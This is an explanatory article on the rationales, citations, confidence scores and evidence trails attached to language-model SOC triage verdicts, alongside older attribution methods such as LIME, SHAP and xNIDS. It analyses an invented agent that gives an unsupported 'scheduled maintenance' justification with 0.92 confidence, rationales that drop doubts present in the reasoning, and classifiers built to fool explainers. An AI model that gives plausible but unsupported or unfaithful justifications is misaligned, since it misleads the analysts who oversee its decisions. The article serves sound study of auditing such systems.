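# Explanations and evidence trails attached to language-model triage verdicts

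## Triage verdicts and what is attached to them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks and investigates signs of attack. Some organizations staff their own SOC, and others hire a provider that monitors many customers. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that SOCs typically have two to ten people and mostly operate around the clock. Several vendors now sell these teams language-model systems that make the first decision on a security alert and attach a justification to it. The justification consists of a written reason, pointers to log records, a confidence score and the searches behind the decision. If the justification is sound, a person can use it to check the decision without repeating the whole investigation.

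### From log record to first decision

Firewalls, servers, laptops and antivirus programs all write logs, each in its own format. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these records, converts them to a common format, stores them for analysts to search, and checks them against rules. When records match a rule, the SIEM raises an alert. People write many of the rules. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers (SOCs), who described choosing the conditions to look for, coding them into the SIEM as rules, and retuning rules that fired too often.

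Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to dismiss it or escalate it for deeper investigation. This work usually falls to tier-1 analysts, the most junior in the SOC. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues describe how one commercial SOC does it in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. Tier-1 analysts there send alerts that point to a successful attack to tier 2, along with the information they collected. They dismiss everything else, which covers false positives, harmless scans, minor policy violations by users, and failed attacks on internet-facing machines. A dismissal at that SOC therefore doesn't rule out an attempted attack.

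A needless escalation wastes a senior analyst's time. A wrongly dismissed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and the attack then continues undetected. Getting the justification right therefore matters more for a dismissal, where it may be the last thing anyone writes about the alert.

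### Why most alerts are harmless

A lead analyst at one SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of its alerts were false positives, and that the team still had to look at them. When the interviewers asked what people meant by "false positive", they found that the term covered different kinds of alert. Some are false alarms, with no security-relevant event behind them. Many more are benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches the activity it was meant to catch, but the activity is legitimate in that environment. For example, a rule may accurately detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, but plenty of companies knowingly run old Java, so their SOCs receive large numbers of accurate alerts that nobody will act on.

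The distinction between the two is not always clear. Another interviewee had a customer that sold something called a drop table, presumably a piece of furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert into web forms, so every sale triggered a database attack alert. The rule had correctly matched the text it was written to match, but the interviewee still thought it was a poor rule.

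In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured this at a single SOC, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, and could connect about 0.01% of them with successful attacks. They also sorted the alerts from 2020 to 2022 by cause. About 27% came from failed attack attempts, and 23.77% remained undetermined even after the researchers reviewed the alert categories with two of the SOC's analysts. At least 48.91% were benign triggers, and the true share may be higher because the researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only on clear evidence. Security firms hired to test the center's defenses accounted for 2.7 million of these alerts, and logging system failures for another 2.6 million.

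These proportions will not hold everywhere. The center runs an open research network, which attracts more outside probing than a closed corporate one, and the data leave out alerts from software on individual machines. The rarity of successful attacks is more likely to hold elsewhere, and it makes triage systems harder to judge because a system that called every alert benign would nearly always be right.

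A verdict of benign trigger is hard to justify because the alert looks the same as one caused by an attack. The deciding fact has to come from elsewhere, such as an inventory of machines, a maintenance schedule or a colleague's memory. Moosmann and colleagues studied a case in which an internal machine was scanning ports across the network and the SIEM had raised 15 alerts over 2,034 logged events. The alerts deserve attention until an analyst looks the machine up in the asset database and finds that it is the company's own vulnerability scanner, which makes the case trivial.

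A verdict of "benign" often rests on a claim about the organization, such as who owns a machine or who scheduled a job, and the information needed to check that claim may not be in the logs. Sometimes nobody has written it down. In the supercomputing center's data, the most persistent "attacker" was active on 573 days, and Yang and colleagues eventually traced it to an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up for testing. An interviewee in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues recalled a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks did not know about it either.

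### The verdict and the four parts of its justification

A triage agent is a language model that can call search and lookup tools before it gives a verdict. Such agents are already in production. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google Cloud reported in June 2026 that its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts.

Triage systems use different verdict labels. The agents from Google and Microsoft label an alert a true or a false positive. The research agent in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) chooses among malicious, benign, uncertain and "requires further investigation", and the last of these sends it back for more data, up to a limit of two passes. The words malicious, benign and undecided cover all of these labels well enough. But "false positive" or "benign" can mean either a false alarm,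 in which case the rule needs repair, or a benign trigger, in which case the rule is fine but may need an exception. A reader can learn which it was only from the justification.

The first part of the justification is the rationale, a natural-language explanation of the verdict. Earlier automation mostly lacked this. Tsegai and colleagues use language models in triage because an analyst can inspect a written rationale and override the decision. In Google Cloud's product documentation, *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the rationale appears as a "summary explanation" of the alert and of how the agent reached its conclusion.

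Citations link claims in the rationale to particular log records or query results. Google Cloud promises in *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation agent* that the agent references its sources so that analysts can follow the steps taken. Microsoft shows key evidence on a card beside the incident, with a graph of the agent's decision-making.

The confidence score is a number or level that indicates how sure the system is. Both people and software can act on it. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes the verdict and the score as outputs that can drive later steps in a playbook (an automated response procedure). A high enough score could therefore determine what happens to an alert before an analyst reads the rationale.

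The last items attached to a verdict are the linked queries, which are the searches the agent ran and the results of each. Google Cloud shows them in an investigation timeline, alongside other steps such as reconstructing which process started which. The evidence trail is the stored record of queries, results, citations and intermediate decisions. A reader who doubts the rationale can check it against this trail, but a reader who doesn't open the trail has to rely on the rationale and the score.

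### An invented alert: WS-14

This invented case is small enough to check by hand. At 02:13 a SIEM raises an alert because workstation WS-14 has run an encoded PowerShell command. PowerShell is the scripting tool built into Windows, and it accepts commands encoded in a form that people can't read at a glance. Administrators' software encodes commands to avoid trouble with special characters, but intruders also do it to hide what they are running. A triage agent investigates the alert and records the following.

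| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Record r1 | Process start at 02:13: the encoded PowerShell command, with a software-management agent as its parent (the program that launched it) |
| Record r2 | Outbound connection to 203.0.113.20 |
| Record r3 | User logon at 01:58 |
| Query q4 | Search of the change calendar, where staff enter planned work: no results |
| Verdict | "Benign, scheduled maintenance, confidence 0.92" |

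The address in r2 comes from a block reserved for documentation, so it belongs to nobody. The example leaves open whether WS-14 was under attack.

Record r1 favors the verdict because management software routinely launches scripts like this one, often at night, but an intruder who had taken over the management server would leave the same record. The connection in r2 could lead to a download server or to an attacker's machine. The logon in r3 could be an employee working late or somebody using a stolen password. None of the three records contains a schedule, and the one search that might have found one returned no results. The agent still gave "scheduled maintenance" as its reason and attached a score of 0.92, which appears to mean that about 92 of every 100 verdicts at that score are right.

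### Plausible, supported, faithful

An analyst could judge the WS-14 justification by whether it is plausible, faithful or supported. The first two are standard terms in research on language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In triage, a plausible explanation convinces the reader, and a faithful one names the factors that actually drove the verdict. The paper also observes that a plausible explanation may have no factual grounding in the input. Security work needs a term for this grounding because the input is a set of log records that someone can check. A claim is supported if the records it cites show it to be true.

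An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, as in three alternative rationales for WS-14 that all end in the verdict "benign".

Suppose the agent writes, "This was the weekly patch run." The explanation is plausible because an analyst who sees 02:13 and a management agent will probably accept it. It is unsupported because no record shows a weekly patch run. If the model was responding to a "low severity" tag on the alert, and would have answered "benign" with any other parent process in r1, the explanation is also unfaithful.

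Suppose the agent writes, "Benign, because a user logged on at 01:58 and the workstation connected to 203.0.113.20." Records r3 and r2 support both claims, but hardly any analyst would accept them as reasons to close the alert. A logon at that hour followed by a connection to an outside address is, if anything, a reason to keep investigating. If the agent actually based its verdict on the parent process in r1, the explanation is unfaithful as well as unconvincing.

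An explanation that is only faithful looks stranger. Suppose the agent writes, "Benign, because machines with names beginning in WS are test machines." No record supports this, and an analyst who knows the network would find it ridiculous. But if the model picked up that notion somewhere and the verdict depended on it, the explanation is faithful. It would also be the most useful of the three to the engineer who maintains the system, because it exposes a fault that will recur on every workstation with such a name.

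Support is judged claim by claim, and a rationale can mix supported claims with unsupported ones. "A management agent launched the command as part of scheduled maintenance" contains one claim that r1 supports and one that nothing supports. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it requires experiments on the model. All three properties are separate from whether the verdict is correct. People can also make the right decision without identifying the cause. The twelve SOC analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause.

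### Who reads the justification

How much each property matters depends on how the explanation is used, as Agarwal and colleagues argue for explanations in general. A triage justification has at least four kinds of reader.

The reviewing analyst needs supported claims to decide whether to let the verdict stand. Claims that are plausible but unsupported make a wrong verdict easier to accept. The review may also come late or never. For example, Microsoft's agent resolves alerts itself when it classifies them as false positives, and leaves open the incidents it classifies as real.

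The next tier receives only alerts that a person or an automated system has escalated. Its analysts start from the information attached to the alert, so an unsupported claim there can lead them to investigate the wrong machine or account.

When the SOC is an outside provider, its customers also need explanations. At one such provider in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts could notify a customer of a threat but had no authority to shut anything down, so the customer had to understand the explanation well enough to act on it. Customers also ask for reasons when the SOC has made a mistake. They often have information the SOC lacks. For example, whoever runs WS-14 could quickly say whether there was maintenance that night.

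An auditor may ask weeks or years later whether a triage decision was reasonable given what the SOC could see at the time. Vendors anticipate this review. Google Cloud announced its agent in 2025 with the promise of a "fully transparent audit log" of its evidence, reasoning and decisions, and Microsoft's product keeps an analyst's stated reason for changing a classification. But a citation is of little use once the record it points to is gone. Yang and colleagues tried to match eleven successful attacks with the alerts they had triggered, but could not recover the alerts for two of them because log entries were missing.

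## Explaining intrusion detectors before language models

Security teams used classifiers to separate malicious from benign activity well before language models could write a rationale. Those classifiers returned a score without a reason. Researchers tried to explain the scores with feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the classifier's output. They also developed tests of whether an explanation reflects how the classifier reached its decision, and many explanations did poorly.

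### A score without a reason

Older intrusion detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that people write to match known attacks. When a signature triggers an alert, an analyst can look up the signature's source, such as a report on the malware it targets. Alerts from machine-learning detectors have no such source, as Eriksson and Grov (2022) point out in *Towards XAI in the SOC*. The analyst instead gets a number showing how far the activity is from what the model treats as normal.

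That number is hard to trace back to a cause. A network detector often works on flows, which summarize an exchange between two machines by its ports, duration, number of packets and protocol flags. A malware detector may take in the permissions an app requests or the instructions in its code. A neural network combines these inputs into weighted sums, then combines those sums in the same way, layer by layer. An Android malware detector that Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt for *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* has two hidden layers of 200 units each. An app's permission to send text messages may well have raised its score, but no single step in the calculation corresponds to that reason.

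In a talk on xNIDS, their tool for explaining intrusion detectors, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) showed "Score: 0.2 Label: Malicious" as a typical detector output. An operator can't tell from this whether to block one connection or the whole machine. Practitioners hesitate to put such detectors into production because they can't see how the models decide, according to Kumar and Thing (2024) in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

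Feature attribution leaves the classifier unchanged and explains one output at a time. For an input with features $x_1, \ldots, x_d$, it returns relevance values $r_1, \ldots, r_d$, one per feature. A positive value means the feature pushed the score toward the verdict, and a negative value means it pushed the score away. White-box methods calculate these values from the network's internal parameters. Black-box methods only need to run the classifier on new inputs, so they also work on a vendor's product whose internals are secret. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods in their general form.

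### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one input. It works as follows.

1. Make several hundred altered copies of the flow or file, each with some of its features changed or set to zero.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, with larger weights for copies closer to the original.
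4. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. Report the features with the largest coefficients.

If $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the linear model, $\tilde{x}_i$ an altered copy and $\pi_x(\tilde{x}_i)$ its weight, step 4 chooses the $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i} \pi_x(\tilde{x}_i)\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i) - g(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The coefficients describe $g$, which matches the classifier only as far as a straight line can approximate it near this input. Because the alterations are random, a second run can produce different coefficients.

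### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the classifier's score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

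The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over every order in which features can be added.

Suppose a detector has two features, an unusual port (A) and a very large upload (B). Its score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

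| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, which add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the total change.

These averages hide how much of the score comes from the combination of features. In this example, A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, so half of the 0.8 rise comes from the combination. Now take a second detector that scores 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.9 with both. Here A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.3 in either order, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.3. If both detectors raise an alert above 0.5, the first would not have raised one without the large upload (0.4), but the second would have (0.6). An analyst who sees only "A 0.5, B 0.3" can't tell whether the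 alert depended on the large upload.

SHAP also has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, because a classifier expects a value for every feature. Absent features are commonly given random values from a reference dataset. In an illustration by Eriksson and Grov, the score falls to 0.1 when a random source address replaces the real one but stays at 0.6 or 0.7 when the real address remains, so the address gets a large share of the credit. A different reference dataset can give different shares.

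The formula covers every subset of features, or about 2.2 trillion subsets for a benchmark with 41 features. General-purpose SHAP software therefore samples subsets and solves the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. For decision trees, a faster algorithm computes exact values.

### LEMNA

LEMNA, published in 2018, was the first of the three designed for security classifiers. It also alters the input and fits a local model, but this one combines several linear models, each with its own weight:

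$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,(b_k \cdot x + e_k).$$

Here $m$ is the number of linear models, and model $k$ has coefficients $b_k$, weight $w_k$ and random noise $e_k$. Several lines can follow a bend in the classifier's decision boundary that one line would cut across.

The second change is a constraint called the fused lasso, which limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighboring features, so neighbors tend to get similar relevance. This makes sense for program code, where adjacent bytes often belong to the same instruction, but less so for packet headers. Wei and colleagues point out that the header fields for TCP and UDP can be next to each other even though a packet uses only one of these protocols.

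### How the methods fared on malware and code

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDF files and one of vulnerabilities in source code. None was a network detector. Besides LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, they tested three white-box methods. Plain gradients measure how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients (IG) add up such changes along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the score, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the inputs.

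In the main test, the researchers removed the features that a method ranked highest and measured how fast the classifier's score for its original verdict fell. A fast fall suggests that the method found features the classifier had used. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two tests of language-model rationales, rely on similar deletions. To measure stability, the researchers ran each method three times on the same input and measured how many of the top features recurred. The averages over the four systems were as follows:

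| Method | Removal test (lower is better) | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

No black-box method scored above 0.5 for stability on any system, so on average at least half of the top features changed between runs. On the malware detector that reads raw instructions, all three scored 0.04 or less. That detector takes inputs with up to half a million features, and the LIME and LEMNA runs used only 500 altered copies each, which is probably far too few.

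The methods also disagreed with one another. On the source-code system, all six picked different top-10 features. In one example, a program fills an array and then copies it into a buffer that is too small. IG gave high relevance to the command that fills the array, while LIME gave it to the copy command and counted the fill command as evidence against a vulnerability.

The methods measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. LIME gives the slope of a fitted line, SHAP an average over combinations of features, and IG an accumulated rate of change. A list of "important features" therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the method and its settings. When two runs of the same method disagree on the same classifier and input, the difference is sampling noise. An auditor who reruns such an explanation a year later may get a different list,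 so the record has to include the original to show what the analyst saw.

Benign verdicts, which in a SOC would be the dismissed alerts, were particularly hard to explain. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fit a local model to altered copies of the input, and some of those copies must cross into the other class for the model to have a boundary to fit. Zeroing a few features often makes a malicious app look benign but rarely makes a benign app look malicious. On one Android detector, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. SHAP returned only zeros for one benign app.

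The white-box methods did return reasons for benign verdicts, but odd ones. Several apps counted as benign because they used a touchscreen, appeared in the launcher and had permission to use the internet, though malicious apps in the dataset often have the same features. The PDF detector relied partly on the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned artifacts of their training data. The explanations looked implausible, but they may well have been faithful to the classifiers.

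An attacker or a dishonest vendor can also exploit black-box methods such as LIME and SHAP. The altered copies of an input that these methods test don't look like real data, so a classifier can be built to detect them and return harmless scores for them while scoring real inputs differently. The explanation would then describe behavior that no real input triggers.

### Explainers for network traffic

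*DeepAID* (2021) explains anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. It finds explanations by optimization, with constraints specific to security data, and the paper reports stable and readable results on three types of detector. Wei and colleagues object that it treats features as independent of one another and explains only the neural network. Kitsune, a widely studied network detector, first extracts features from packets and groups them, and DeepAID leaves out both steps.

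xNIDS addresses a problem that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA do not address. Many network detectors use earlier packets when scoring a new one, so an explanation of the latest packet alone can miss the cause. xNIDS first looks for a short stretch of history that reproduces the original score to within 0.01, doubling or halving the length as it searches. It then removes irrelevant hosts and protocols. Next it creates altered copies, mostly of the more recent packets. Finally it fits a linear model that can keep or drop whole groups of related fields, such as all TCP fields.

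Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four network detectors against LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, IG and LRP. In the removal test, xNIDS scored between 0.316 and 0.430, where lower is again better. LRP was the best of the older methods on all four detectors, at 0.409 to 0.507. LEMNA was the worst on three of them, although it was designed for security. Stability for xNIDS was at least 0.807, and no other black-box method exceeded 0.640. The researchers designed and tuned xNIDS themselves, so these margins would be more convincing if an independent group had measured them.

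The comparison also shows that a ranking of explanation methods can transfer poorly from one kind of detector to another. IG had the best removal score in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues, but on the network detectors it did worse than LIME in three of four cases. A SOC that picks an explanation method based on published results for another kind of detector may choose a poor one.

Benign samples were difficult here too. When Wei and colleagues set the supposedly important features of benign traffic to zero, the detectors called at most 8.4% of the altered samples anomalous. Copying in values from the nearest attack sample instead raised the share to between 21.8% and 28.1%.

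### What analysts made of SHAP and LIME

Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one enterprise's SOC about such explanations. Each person saw an alert from a conventional signature and a similar one from a neural network. They saw the neural network's alert with no explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. Both alerts concerned reconnaissance, the probing that often precedes an attack.

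The signature alert's title identified the activity as a scan with the tool nmap, and the alert listed the two addresses and ports involved. For the neural network, the interviewees received a table of the three highest-scoring features. The SHAP version of the table is below, with the descriptions reworded.

| Feature | Meaning | Value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto | Protocol (here IPv6 with nothing after its header) | ipv6-no | 0.18 |
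| sttl | Time to live of packets from the source | 254 | 0.14 |
| swin | TCP window size that the source advertised | 0 | 0.09 |

They also received a summary of the training data and a text on how the features might have influenced the score.

The interviewees found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, though rigid in what it could detect. They also saw some value in the feature lists. One said that SHAP and LIME showed values "I never would have thought of checking" and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. As a group, however, they didn't think either kind of alert was faster to analyze. They thought the machine-learning alerts required more knowledge and didn't explain enough for them to make a decision. Many wanted to know more about the model, which surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details. Ten people from one organization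 are too few to show how common these views are, and most of them were used to signatures.

Most of what the analysts wanted from a good alert was not in the feature list. They asked what had triggered the alert, which machines were internal, where the sensors were, what services were running and what earlier analysts had concluded about similar alerts. SHAP can't supply any of this because the classifier never received it.

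Even a correct attribution leaves the reader to work out what happened. On a network scan, xNIDS picked out LLMNR, NBNS and SSDP, three protocols that machines use to find each other and their services. The names alone don't describe a scan, though an operator who knows that attackers try many protocols in search of a weakness will recognize one. The SHAP table leaves even more to work out, because a time to live of 254 could be typical of scanning or only of the machines that produced the attack traffic in the training data.

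For WS-14, the workstation with the encoded PowerShell command, an attribution method might attribute most of a benign score to the parent process. That would help an engineer understand how the classifier works, but the reviewing analyst needs to know whether anybody scheduled maintenance that night, which the attribution doesn't show.

### Attribution in 2026

Researchers still publish new attribution methods for intrusion detection, and most explainable detectors still provide only feature attribution, according to *From Detection to Response* (2026). *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) lists explainability among the field's greatest challenges and warns that operators may ignore even correct alerts.

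One of these difficulties is that randomly altered copies of a flow can describe traffic that cannot exist, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags or an average packet size above the maximum. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove that two detectors can agree on all traffic that obeys protocol rules and still get different explanations if the explanation method also runs them on traffic that breaks those rules. They built versions of LIME, SHAP, IG and a related white-box method that account for protocol rules, and tested them on four public datasets with three types of classifier.

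Ordinary LIME gave identical top features on every run in six of twelve settings, a perfect stability score. When its altered copies had to follow the protocol rules, its average stability in those six settings dropped to 0.575. The new version changed both the sampling and the repair of impossible values, so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. But the perfect scores evidently depended on how LIME built its copies, and repeatability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

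Agreement between methods was also low. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each dataset and found average rank correlations of 0.256 to 0.309, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between classifiers, since many pairs involved two different models. But even with the same model, LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of −0.137 on one dataset. High agreement can also be misleading. Two of the protocol-aware methods reached correlations above 0.9 on three datasets, partly because they used the same model and the same rule for choosing a reference input.

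Other work tries to connect features to events. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, present a system that isolates the suspect packets, finds the groups of features that mattered and translates them into terms analysts use. They report that it beats xNIDS on measures of group relevance and roughly matches it on the usual feature-level measures. *DeepWeave* (2026) avoids after-the-fact attribution for attacks. In one of its designs, the detector can raise an attack alert only through a named rule, so the rule is part of the decision. This guarantee doesn't extend to dismissals. Across the reported tests, the rules caught between 80% and 99% of the attacks in a class.

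In *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, Poinkar and Kazi (2026) make the most striking claim of benefit to analysts. Their system, ExTriage, supplements SHAP with a counterfactual sentence stating which feature values would have led to a less severe classification. They report that 24 professional analysts took 47.3 seconds per alert with a label alone, 15.4 with SHAP, and 8.2 with SHAP and the counterfactual. Accuracy was also higher with the counterfactual than with SHAP alone.

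These figures need independent confirmation. The paper appeared in a minor journal and contains errors. It lists a method called Anchors among those that Warnecke and colleagues compared, but they didn't test it. It cites a paper about companies' adoption of generative AI for a finding about analysts' error rates. It also credits SHAP with a small gain in classification accuracy, although SHAP only describes scores that a classifier has already produced. A sixfold gain in speed would also be surprising, because analysts in the Norwegian interviews saw no time advantage.

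### From features to prose

In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried using language models to turn technical output into sentences. They started with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a flow lasted longer than some number of milliseconds. The path through the tests records exactly how the tree reached its decision, so nobody has to estimate which features mattered. But people without a background in machine learning find the path hard to read.

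The researchers trained a decision tree at most four tests deep on a dataset of 600,000 flows, where it was right 98.7% of the time. They produced two explanations for each of ten decisions. A rule-based program wrote one by filling in a fixed sentence for every test on the path through the tree. GPT-4 wrote the other, using the tree, descriptions of the features, the path with its thresholds and values, and the tree's verdict, with instructions to explain the result in simple terms.

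Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, read the explanations and took a quiz on what the tree would have decided if a feature had had a different value. Readers of the rule-based text answered an average of 12.4 out of 25 questions correctly, and readers of the GPT-4 text 17.3. Ziems and colleagues report this as a 39.5% improvement, which is relative to the rule-based score. The share of correct answers rose from about 50% to 69%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the standard deviations were large, at 6.5 and 5.6 questions. The researchers also found that explanations got worse as trees got deeper.

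The quiz is a good test of whether a reader can predict the classifier's behavior, but it doesn't test whether the verdict was right or whether everything in the text was true. GPT-4's explanations included background knowledge about why a feature might indicate an attack, and the evaluators rated its use of such knowledge highly. That knowledge came from the language model, not from the tree, which contained only thresholds.

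In *ExAI5G* (2026), such additions can easily pass as findings. Its sample explanation describes a gap of 0.001 seconds between packets as "strongly suggesting automated activity". A language model then rates how useful each explanation would be to a security professional. An explanation gets four points out of five if it gives a reason for suspicion in relevant security terms. The rating prompt contains the explanation but not the traffic, so an explanation can score well for a convincing reason that no record supports.

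In the study by Ziems and colleagues, a separate program made the decision and left a complete record of its decision path, so anyone could catch such an addition by comparing the text with that record. A triage agent explains a verdict it reached itself, and there is no such record to check its rationale against.

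## How a triage agent produces a verdict and its record

A triage agent can leave a good record of its searches, although it can't show how it reached its decision as exactly as a decision tree can. A language model only reads and writes text, so it can't open a SIEM itself. Separate software has to run every search for it, and that software can log the query and the result.

### From alert to verdict

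For the encoded PowerShell command on WS-14, the exchange between the model and the software might go as follows.

1. The software sends the model a prompt with the alert, instructions for the investigation, a list of tools and the required format for the answer.
2. The model writes a request to search for processes that started on WS-14 around 02:13.
3. The software checks that the request is valid, runs the search, and stores the query and the result. The search returns record r1, which names the management agent as the parent process.
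4. The software adds r1 to the prompt and calls the model again. The model asks for outbound connections and then for logons, which produces r2 and r3.
5. The model requests q4, the search of the change calendar, and gets an empty list back.
6. The model writes its answer instead of another request. If it keeps asking for more data, the software stops it after a set number of steps.

The model receives only what the software puts in the prompt. Software often truncates long results, because prompts are limited in length and longer ones cost more. Suppose WS-14 made 300 outbound connections that night and the software passed on only five, including r2. A claim in the rationale that all the other connections looked normal would then cover 299 connections, though the model received only four of them.

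In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, the software returned at most five rows per database query. Under such a limit, the model can still receive a total, since one row can hold a count of thousands of alerts from the same address, but when a query matches thousands of individual records, the model doesn't receive most of them. An evidence trail should therefore store how many rows matched as well as the rows the model received.

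Agents usually give the final answer in a structured format that other software can read. For WS-14 it might look like this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "benign",
  "confidence": 0.92,
  "events": ["r1", "r2", "r3", "q4"],
  "summary": "A software-management agent launched the encoded command as part of scheduled maintenance."
}
```

Software can check that the verdict is one of the permitted words, that the confidence lies between 0 and 1, and that the summary isn't empty. This answer passes these checks, although no record shows any scheduled maintenance. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it had already written "benign" when it began the summary. The reasons can influence the verdict only if the model writes them first.

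### The tool log, the reasoning and the rationale

An investigation can produce three kinds of text that look much alike on an analyst's screen.

| Text | Who writes it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The software that runs the searches | Which queries ran, when they ran and what they returned |
| Reasoning | The model, while it works toward an answer | That the model wrote down a certain consideration along the way |
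| Rationale | The model, for the reader | What the system told the reader |

The tool log is the most reliable part of the record because the model doesn't write it, as long as nobody can edit it afterward. AIDA, the triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed, keeps its history in an append-only ledger for this reason or a similar one. For WS-14, the log would prove that the agent searched the change calendar and got nothing back, but not that it searched the right calendar or that the empty result influenced the verdict.

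The reasoning is the text a model writes before it answers. For WS-14 it might include the sentence "No change ticket, but the parent process and the hour fit patching, so this is probably maintenance." An analyst would find that sentence very useful, but some providers of commercial models withhold the reasoning or return only a summary, so the SOC can't read the original.

Even complete reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, describes training a model to reason step by step before it classifies an alert. The model generated many reasoning texts, and CrowdStrike trained it further on those that ended in the correct verdict. A later stage rewarded correct, well-formed answers. As CrowdStrike describes them, neither stage checked the individual steps, so training could reinforce reasoning with a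 false step if the verdict was right.

CrowdStrike calls the resulting text "auditable" and reports 82.6% accuracy for the verdicts, compared with roughly 55% to 71% for leading general-purpose models. Those figures are evidence that reasoning improved the verdicts, but they don't measure whether the reasoning was supported or faithful.

The rationale is the text most readers see, and it can omit doubts that were in the reasoning. If the model wrote "probably maintenance" in its reasoning and "scheduled maintenance" in its rationale, an analyst reading only the rationale can't tell that the maintenance was a guess. The rationale's claims need checking against the tool log, even when they sound sensible.

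### A single pass

In the simplest design, software gathers some information about the alert, puts it all in one prompt and calls the model once for a verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small example. Its software added the importance of the affected machine and some threat intelligence to six synthetic alerts, and a language model decided whether to escalate or close each one and gave a rationale. The model got all six right, while a set of fixed rules missed one of the attacks. Six alerts are too few to establish much, and the test did not score the rationales.

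A single pass helps the reader by keeping all the evidence in the prompt, so any fact in the rationale that isn't there came from the model. But the model can't gather more evidence, and an alert on its own often contains too little for a verdict.

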